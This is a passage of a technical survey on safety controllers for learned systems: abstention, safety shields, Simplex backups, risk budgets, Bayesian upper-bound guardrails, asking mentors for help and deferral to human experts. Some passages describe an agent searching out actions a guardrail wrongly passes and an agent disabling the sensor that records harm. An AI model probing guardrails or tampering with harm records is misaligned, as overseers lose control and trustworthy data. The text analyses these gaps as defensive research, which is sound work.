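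The guarantees also assume that the mix of cases in use will be the same as in calibration. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) calculates that if the mix changes, the bound rises by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. A small increase hardly matters when the limit is 10%, but it can far exceed a strict limit. If 1% of accepted cases are of a new kind that always ends in harm, about 1 in 100 accepted cases will end in harm, even if the certified limit is 1 in 10,000.

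Bai and Jin extend their method to one kind of change, in which the mix of states shifts but the probability of each outcome in a given state stays the same. Yu and Liu's theory does not cover any change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's overall risk was above the limit. The risk of accepted cases exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers, and adjusting the threshold during use at any of seven speeds did not prevent this.

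## Applying abstention inside a safety controller

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the situations a controller faces don't depend on its earlier actions. But in a moving vehicle, each action affects the next situation. A controller can therefore accept a case for good reasons and, a few seconds later, be in a state where neither acting nor falling back is safe.

### Keeping the fallback available

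Suppose a self-driving car's only fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop. It approaches a tunnel that has no shoulder and takes 60 seconds to drive through. Traffic at the entrance is light and the selection score is high, so a controller that considers only the current state drives in. Halfway through, smoke makes the traffic ahead hard to predict. The score drops below the threshold, so the controller abstains, but the car can stop only in a lane with traffic behind it.

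The score may have been accurate for the next few seconds, but it was a mistake to assume that the car could still abstain later. It needed to decide at the last shoulder before the tunnel, using a forecast that covered the full minute until the next shoulder. If it can predict traffic only 20 seconds ahead, it should not enter the tunnel unless it has another fallback that works inside, such as slowly following the vehicle in front to the exit.

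A safety shield is software that checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a system with a finite number of states. Let F(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow if the controller takes action a in state s, and let D be the set of states in which the fallback works. The shield then applies

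a if F(s, a) ⊆ D, and the fallback action otherwise

In words, every possible next state must be one in which the fallback still works.

This condition is enough to keep the system safe indefinitely. Suppose the car starts in D. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is also in D. If it fails, the fallback acts, and D includes only states from which the fallback leads to another state in D. So the car never leaves D, however bad the learned controller is.

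The condition ignores probabilities, so a single possible next state outside D rules out the action, even if the chance of reaching it is one in a billion. This works for a robot on a grid, where Jin and colleagues tested their shield. On a real road almost anything could happen, so applying the condition literally would rule out every action. Practical versions either consider only the next states within some error bound or require the system to stay in D with high probability.

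### Backup controllers and the Simplex architecture

Engineers used this idea long before they applied it to learned controllers. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing control software while the system is running. Crenshaw (2008) traces the more general idea of switching between a simple, highly reliable controller and a high-performance one to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

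*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on such designs. A primary controller proposes actions, a monitor checks for problems, and decision logic switches to a backup controller when necessary. Nobody has to verify the primary controller, which could be a neural network or a person.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe. A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because no action can prevent the crash. A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at b metres per second squared needs at least v²/(2b) metres to stop before the wall. At v = 20 and b = 5, that distance is 40 metres.

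When the safe states are too complicated to work out in advance, the controller can test them one at a time by simulation:

1. Predict the next state if the proposed action goes ahead.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. Accept the action if the simulated path breaks no safety limit and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as parked off the road.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback now.

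Suppose the car makes one decision per second and its planner always proposes to keep going at 20 metres per second. At 65 metres from the wall, continuing would leave 45 metres, which is enough to stop, so the controller accepts the proposal. At 45 metres, continuing would leave only 25, which is too little, so the controller brakes and the car stops 5 metres from the wall. A controller that checked only whether the car could stop from its current position would accept the proposal at 45 metres, and the car would crash.

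The fallback also has to be predictable. In this example, the car has to brake once it is less than 60 metres away. If the road might be wet and b could be as low as 4, that distance rises to 70 metres, or to about 87 if b could be as low as 3. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulations of the fallback can become less accurate the longer it takes to reach safety. A selection score that measures only how well the controller can predict its main action can therefore be high even when the fallback is unpredictable.

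The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a system of this kind, simulates a recovery manoeuvre during flight and starts it when the predicted path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

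The requirements forbid the fallback during landing and aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. They also rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because of the harm false alarms can do. One pilot told the developers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Users can likewise abandon a safety controller that abstains too readily. In a 1995 study to time the manoeuvre, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

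The original Simplex design relies on a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation. If the backup controller's new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This approach still depends on predictability, because the stored plan is only as reliable as the forecast used to check it.

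### Errors at the edge of the safe region

The controller switches too late to recover if the builder overestimates D, and sooner than necessary if the builder underestimates it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes one way to add a margin, which is to shrink D by the furthest the state could move in one time step. For the car above, this margin is 20 metres.

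A safety margin set for the worst conditions is larger than necessary in ordinary ones. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) certify separate safe regions for different conditions in advance, then construct the region that fits the current context during operation. They also give the system several backup controllers, since one may recover from states where another cannot. In tests with a path-following robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected the robot from a learned controller's errors. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

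Near the edge of D, tiny changes can switch the fallback on and off repeatedly, which wears out machinery and may leave a robot stuck at the boundary with its task unfinished. A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition. For example, a selective controller could abstain when its score falls below 0.8 and resume only when the score rises above 0.9. Jin and colleagues instead simulate how the shield would respond over the next several steps and choose the safe action that best serves the goal. In their grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best route.

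### Trusted regions that grow with data

So far the controller has had a reliable model of the system. If the model is learned, the controller must also estimate where the model is reliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses both requirements with Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a controller and a safety filter together.

The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks that predict the next state. From the disagreement between them, Eisele and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty comes from limited data, separately from the system's own noise. The trusted region is

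E = { (s, a) : uncertainty from limited data ≤ λ }

The region consists of state-action pairs, so an unusual action can be untrusted even in a familiar state. A noisy situation can still be trusted if the model has learned how noisy it is.

The filter must keep the system away from failures and inside E. A state qualifies only if some policy starting there would do both for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The method cannot guarantee safety indefinitely, because the noise is unbounded and an extreme disturbance will eventually occur.

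In training, the filter gains 1 point for each step inside the safe part of E and loses 100 for leaving it, whether by failing or by entering an untrusted state. It therefore learns to avoid states that, like the tunnel, lead out of the trusted region a few steps later. During use, it replaces a rejected action with the nearest permitted one, so it changes the controller's behaviour no more than necessary.

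The region grows as the method repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter entirely inside the model, where failures do no damage.
3. Train the controller with the filter switched on, partly in the real environment, and add the new data to the rest.

The new data usually include situations near the edge of E, so the next model can be trusted over a wider area.

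This approach depends on the networks being accurate where they agree. Eisele and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole. In their version, the cart also has to travel almost to the end of its track. They took the models from the first five rounds of one training run and applied 32 random actions in each state on two grids of 81 by 81 states. Every prediction inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01. The accurately modelled region was considerably larger than the trusted region, so the filter also excluded places where the model was accurate.

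This is a direct test for silent errors that any builder with a simulator can copy, but it covers only part of the problem. One grid varied the cart's position and speed with the pole upright and still, and the other varied the pole's angle and speed with the cart still in the centre. To reach the goal, the cart has to move fast while the pole leans, which neither grid includes. The test also measured errors over only a single step, and small errors can build up over many steps.

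Over ten training runs on CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run. On CartPole and a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. These counts exclude any failures while the researchers collected the initial data, which they did without safety constraints. This took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for the walking robot, which has 17 state variables and six action variables. The walking robot's trusted region also expanded less. For a real robot that must not fall, collecting the initial data may be the most dangerous part of the process.

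*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee by using a stricter rule, which requires every plan to be able to return the system to a known safe set under every model of its dynamics that fits the data. In practice, the system rarely has to return because it makes a new plan first. Among the plans that meet the rule, it gives priority to those that could lead to informative states. With high probability, the system stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded and that the builder knows a limit on how complicated the dynamics are.

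Even this method cannot find every safe way of acting, because it can only expand its trusted region outwards from where it starts, by small, safe changes. If two safe ways of flying a drone are separated by unsafe ones, the drone cannot get from one to the other.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to widen the safety margin instead of marking out a region. Its controller subtracts a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the predicted next state and requires the result to be safe. But the formula averages the noise that each network in the ensemble predicts and leaves out the disagreement between networks, so the margin may not widen in unfamiliar states. A controller also needs some rule for when no safe next state exists, because the car still has to act. In that case, the *CAPSULE* controller relaxes the safety constraint, with a large penalty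 for each relaxation, and chooses the action that violates it least.

### How risk adds up over a run

A probability of harm that looks small for one action can be intolerable over many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of harm. The chance that none of them causes harm is 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.93.

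To derive a limit for each step, let R be the highest acceptable chance of harm over a run of n steps, and let p be the chance at each step if there has been no harm so far. The run meets its limit if

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ R, so p ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n) ≈ R/n

The table shows the result for R = 1%.

| Run | Decisions | Highest chance of harm per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short episode | 25 | about 1 in 2,500 |
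| Longer task | 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Eight hours at ten decisions per second | 288,000 | about 1 in 29 million |

A limit per decision means little unless the builder also states how often the controller decides, because doubling the number of decisions per second with the same limit on each roughly doubles the limit on the whole run.

A 10% risk at each of 25 steps accumulates to 93% if the risks are independent, but it can accumulate to less if they are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car's brakes are faulty, and that faulty brakes would fail on first use. Using the brakes 25 times then carries a total risk of 10%, because one success shows that they work. Limiting the risk at each step to R/n keeps the total within R in both cases, because the chance of at least one harm is never higher than the sum of the chances at each step.

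The fallback uses up part of the allowance too. If the controller accepts a share c of decisions with selective risk r, and the fallback causes harm with probability q in the rest, the run is within its limit if

n × [c·r + (1 − c)·q] ≤ R

With 1,000 decisions, R = 1% and 90% coverage, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per fallback use allows the same risk per accepted action. If the risk per fallback use is 1 in 10,000, the fallback alone uses up the entire allowance. A stricter threshold would then push the total risk over the allowance, because the controller would use the fallback more often.

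Calibrating decisions one at a time has another drawback in a controller, because a new threshold changes which actions the controller takes and therefore which states it reaches. The builder can avoid this by fixing the threshold and treating each complete run as one case. The binomial bound from the previous section then applies if the runs are independent, even though the decisions within a run are not. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs cause harm, the builder needs 299 runs without harm, including during fallbacks. At eight hours each, that is about 2,400 hours of driving.

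A controller that keeps a running risk budget must hold enough in reserve to reach safety, because a car that uses up its budget halfway through a tunnel still faces risk whether it stops or drives on.

### An upper bound on harm

These limits are useful only if the controller can estimate the probability of harm. Several theories of how the world works may fit the data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm from any plausible theory. They do not average the theories by posterior weight (the probability of each theory given the data), because a correct warning from an unlikely theory can have almost no effect on the average.

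A parameter α between 0 and 1 determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least likely and divides each theory's weight by the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A theory is plausible if the result is at least α. The table shows an invented example.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight divided by running total | Probability of harm |
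|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.5, only theory 1 is plausible and the estimate is 0.001. With α = 0.2, theory 2 is also plausible and the estimate is 0.01. With α = 0.05, all three are plausible and the estimate is 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.05. If the guardrail blocks actions with an estimate above 0.1, it will block this one only when α is 0.1 or less. If theory 3 is true, a guardrail that uses a larger α or the weighted average will allow an action that causes harm half the time.

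Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is an upper bound under certain conditions. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory, meaning its probability before any data arrive. If

α < δ × P*

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. Unlike the guarantees from held-out data, this one doesn't require the cases to be independent.

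The proof relies on the data coming from the true theory, which means that the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's posterior weight never rises. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P*. Since δ × P* is above α and no running total can exceed 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, so the highest estimate among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

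The bound also applies to a whole run. If the guardrail blocks every action with an estimate above C, the chance of harm from n accepted actions is at most δ + nC. To keep it at or below 1% over 25 actions, a builder could use δ = 0.005 and C = 0.0002.

The main weakness is the assumption about P*. The true theory must be among those the system considers, and the builder must know roughly how much prior weight it has to choose α. Neither is realistic for a complicated environment, where every available theory is probably wrong in some respect. A theory that is nearly right about most things may still be wrong about a rare kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work could use partial explanations, which would not require one theory to be correct about everything.

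### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its features and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s have a 1. The agent learns about the hidden list from the rewards it receives, which vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

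The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with various limits C on the estimated probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions for small C, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Weighted average of all theories | No explosions for small C, but frequent ones for larger C |
| Upper bound, α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent |
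| Upper bound, α close to 0 | Blocked almost everything, so explosions and rewards were both low |
| Upper bound, intermediate α | Similar to the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |

The guardrail that uses the true theory still fails at C = 0.1 because risk accumulates over repeated choices. An arm whose average reward is 2 below the threshold has a 2.3% chance of exploding each time it is chosen. That is below the limit of 0.1, so the arm is allowed, but choosing it 25 times gives a 44% chance of at least one explosion.

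The researchers also compared the estimates with the true probabilities of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random with no guardrail. With a large α, the estimates were too high more often than the theory requires, but mostly for less dangerous arms. For arms with a true probability of harm of 0.5, they were usually too low. A builder who checks only a guardrail's average performance could therefore miss its failures on the actions that most need blocking.

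The theorem does not rule this out. The hidden list has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at first, so P* is 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent probably can't do much unless α is well above this.

This was also a favourable test, because the true theory was always on the list and the system could calculate every posterior weight. Even so, the upper bound did not clearly beat the simple average. A builder might still prefer the upper bound where a mistake would be catastrophic and abstaining does little harm, as in this game, where blocking every arm just ends the episode. In the tunnel, some plausible theory might predict disaster for every option, including the fallback. The same guardrail would then need a way to compare the options, as the 2026 log-odds guardrail does by measuring risk relative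 to abstaining.

### Overcaution and gaps in the estimate

More data does not always fix overcaution. Suppose a theory agrees with the true one about everything seen so far but predicts disaster if the system takes a certain untried action. If the theory's prior weight is high enough for it to count as plausible, the guardrail blocks the action, so the system never collects the observation that would refute the theory. A larger α would exclude the theory but might also exclude a correct warning. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

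Physical controllers can also learn about new actions from familiar ones, because similar actions usually have similar effects. For example, Dyna-SAuR can learn about a slightly faster movement from movements it already predicts reliably. This doesn't help when an action is unlike anything the system has done before, or when its effects differ sharply from those of similar actions, as with the first step off a ledge.

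The opposite danger is that the agent finds actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Suppose a learned guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000. It will almost certainly catch a single dangerous action proposed at random, but an agent that searches through 5,000 dangerous actions has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. This can happen without any intent to harm if dangerous actions tend to bring higher rewards, as in the bandit game, and the agent keeps looking for the most rewarding action the guardrail will allow. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

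A threshold calibrated on one agent's proposals may therefore fail for a more capable agent, even if nothing else has changed. Builders should test the guardrail against an agent that is trying to get past it. The Simplex condition is less vulnerable because it covers every possible next state, so its guarantee holds whichever action the agent proposes. But it holds only where the model's error bounds are right, and a capable enough agent might find where they are wrong.

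Dyna-SAuR reduces this problem by treating untrusted states as failures, so the controller can't exploit predictions on which the ensemble disagrees. It also penalises the controller during training whenever the filter corrects it. Neither measure helps when all the networks make the same mistake, because the filter then doesn't intervene. The training order could also let a controller discover weaknesses in the filter that its predecessor never found, because each filter learns from the previous controller's behaviour and random actions, then stays fixed while the next controller trains. The low failure counts suggest that this was rare in the two tasks tested.

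An agent might also interfere with the record of harm. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when the system records harm make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so ordinary data can't separate them. If someone disables the sensor, the new data will favour the second theory, and the guardrail may then classify unrecorded harm as safe. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories will probably still count as plausible until the recording first fails. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the guardrail may no longer have the data it needs to detect the next one.

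## Handing decisions to a human

A controller that can't safely try an unfamiliar action can ask someone who already knows what to do. For some problems, it has no other way to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't find out beforehand which is which. It can't undo the choice, so no method of learning by trial can guarantee a good result.

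Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. In some results, an agent is judged only on how well it does from its current state onwards. By that standard, an agent stuck with permanently low reward counts as successful, because nothing it could do would improve its reward.

### What an agent can gain by asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. If the mentor would get through a run with probability 99% and the agent with probability 90%,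 the regret is 0.09. The aim is for the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help to both approach zero as runs get longer.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If the agent in state x copies what the mentor did in a similar state x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

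Even with this assumption, the answer in general is no. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor would certainly survive and the agent almost certainly won't.

The proof divides the possible states, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. A separate coin flip determines which is which, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The risky action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. But the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even if it knows every state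 in advance.

The agent fails here because the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern at all. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with states that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in the class can vary from case to case.) Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero:

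1. Give every candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. At a few randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. At the other steps, look through the stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes.
4. If that state is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

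The first two steps limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the last two limit the damage from each departure. If the agent departs 200 times and each departure adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.2%. Longer runs use a smaller threshold, which shrinks this total towards zero.

The check in step 3 is stricter than an ordinary test for unfamiliar states because it depends on the proposed action. If the mentor took a different action in a familiar state, the agent will still ask for help there.

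### Adding reward, and the price in questions

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. The 2025 paper extends the result to reward, in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. It measures regret by comparing the total reward that the agent and the mentor would each collect from the same starting point. If the mentor enters a state with permanently high reward and the agent enters one with permanently low reward, the agent's regret grows with every step.

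The proof splits this regret into the reward lost because the agent reaches worse states than the mentor would and the reward lost because it takes worse actions in the states it reaches. Local generalization limits both. If an algorithm keeps the total irreversible damage below R in every environment that meets the assumptions, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R. Since R goes to zero as runs get longer, so does the average regret per step.

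The guarantee may require the agent to ask often when a state takes many numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks is roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table applies this bound to the two simulated tasks from the previous section and to a one-dimensional problem.

| Problem | Numbers describing a state | Bound on share of questions in a million steps | Steps needed for a bound of 1% |
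|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| CartPole | 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| Walking robot | 17 | 68% | 10⁷² |

These are worst-case bounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent starting with recorded demonstrations might need to ask far fewer questions, and they say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The theorem therefore shows how much an agent could achieve with a mentor's help if the problem of detecting predictable states were already solved.

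*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the distance with the agent's forecast of its future reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts by believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below. With L = 100 and rewards otherwise close to 1, this happens once it sees about a 2% chance of getting −100 permanently.

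The agent also hands over at random times, increasingly rarely, so that it can learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove a safety guarantee that if a short computer program could recognise some event, the agent's own policy won't cause it until a mentor has. This guarantee doesn't cover harms that are too complicated to describe briefly.

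The guarantee is again for the very long run. Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99 (each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before), random handovers alone would still leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps. The agent is also a variant of AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer can run exactly.

### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

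In these theorems the system's performance is measured against the mentor's, so asking the mentor never makes things worse. But a real reviewer can be less accurate than the model. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of melanomas without pigment, which a model may recognise poorly and a doctor even less well.

When all errors are equally bad and asking is free, Soen and colleagues' rule for deferring to a fallible expert reduces to comparing two probabilities, as Mozannar and Sontag show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Let Y be the right answer and M the expert's answer. The system should defer in state x if

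highest P(Y = y | x) over all answers y ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the model's chance of being right, and the right side is the expert's. The table compares this rule with one that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. It uses invented probabilities for four equally common kinds of case.

| Case | Model right | Doctor right | Defer if model is unsure | Defer if doctor is better |
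|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 97% | 95% | model | model |
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | doctor | model |
| Rash explained by the patient's history | 85% | 98% | model | doctor |
| Blurred photograph, patient present | 55% | 90% | doctor | doctor |
| Average accuracy | 74% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Both rules send half the cases to the doctor, but they choose different ones. The rule based on the model's uncertainty does worse than the doctor would alone, because it sends her melanomas she can't recognise and leaves the model to handle rashes she could have explained.

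To apply the better rule, a builder has to estimate how often the expert is right in each kind of case. One method is to train the model first, then train a second model to predict the expert's errors, and compare the expected error rates of the first model and the expert. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the first model is too simple to fit every case. Suppose the expert is perfect on a large group of cases, and a simple model could fit the smaller remaining group but not both groups at once. If the model is trained on all the cases, it may fit neither group well. Training it only on the smaller group would work better, since the expert will handle the rest.

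They therefore train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. If p_y is the probability the network gives to the right answer and p_d the probability it gives to deferring, the loss for one case is

−log p_y − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) × log p_d

With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss reproduces the rule. For the melanoma without pigment, p_d settles at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and the model's best answer gets 0.6/1.5 = 0.40, so the model answers. The method needs only a record of the expert's past answers alongside the correct ones, but for a safety controller that record may contain very few emergencies.

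Sometimes neither the model nor the human should decide alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four possible answers, where two yes-or-no facts together determine the right one. The model knows one fact and a doctor knows the other, so each alone is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can raise the accuracy above 50%, but if the doctor tells the model the missing fact, the accuracy is 100%.

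The same applies to a car that queries a remote operator about whether the road ahead is closed instead of handing over the driving. The operator can see or look up something the car can't, while the car has better measurements of its own speed and distances. If people can answer only a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to refer the ones where an answer would reduce the expected loss most, which aren't always the ones where the model is least certain.

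### How the deferred cases change the reviewer

The deferral rule treats the expert's accuracy on a case as fixed, but it can depend on which other cases the system sends. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first checked which cases three deferral methods send to the expert. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up only 3.2% of the training images, and the methods deferred 38–48% of that class when they deferred 10% of all cases. In a set of galaxy photographs, removing training examples of one class raised its share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

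They then tested how such a mix affects people. They recruited 300 volunteers online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each volunteer classified 150 galaxy images, all deferred by one of the methods, as smooth or not smooth. One group saw 75 of each kind, another saw 135 smooth galaxies and 15 others, and the third saw 15 smooth galaxies and 135 others. The images came from the same two pools, and nobody received feedback or a warning about the mix.

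| Group | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. The overall averages imply that accuracy on non-smooth galaxies was about 78% in the balanced group and about 65% in the group where those galaxies made up 90% of the images. The averages differ by about ten percentage points, but the researchers' test for an overall difference between the groups was not significant. This is probably because the test weights both kinds of galaxy equally, so gains on the rare kind offset losses on the common kind. The drop in the averages still matters because a reviewer's workload is mostly the common kind.

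Unexpectedly, people were better at identifying the rare kind, whereas in studies of airport screening and similar tasks they tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the two unbalanced groups, switching to the other answer was more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the volunteers were not experts. A radiologist who knows how rare a disease is may react differently. Telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind is an easy precaution, but the study did not test whether it works.

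A deferral rule can lower human accuracy by changing the mix of cases people see. Suppose a model is right on 68% of smooth galaxies, and a builder measures people's accuracy on a balanced sample as 72%. The rule then defers all the smooth galaxies. If these come to dominate the queue, people's accuracy could fall to 62%, below the model's. The builder should therefore measure human accuracy on the mix of cases the rule sends, and measure it again whenever the threshold changes.

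Accuracy also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites an experiment with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method adds a network that tracks time and the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. The paper tests it on simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with a standard deferral system, the method raised the combined system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar with those people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

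Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system kept 3.0 of the 3.3 points gained for the person whose accuracy fell most. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence of when that person has recovered, so it has to keep sending them an occasional case.

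Comparing the model with the person shows only which is more reliable. When the person is tired after a long shift and the model predicts the situation badly, both may be too unreliable to make the decision. A safety controller also needs a limit on absolute risk and a fallback that depends on neither the model nor the person.

### Evidence from breast cancer screening

The largest test of these ideas in everyday use comes from Germany's breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

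The AI system sorted the examinations in the AI group into three categories. It tagged the 59% it found least suspicious as "normal", marked the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net", and left the remaining 39% unclassified, which amounts to abstaining. Radiologists still read every examination. If they found nothing in a safety-net examination, the system then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which they could accept or reject.

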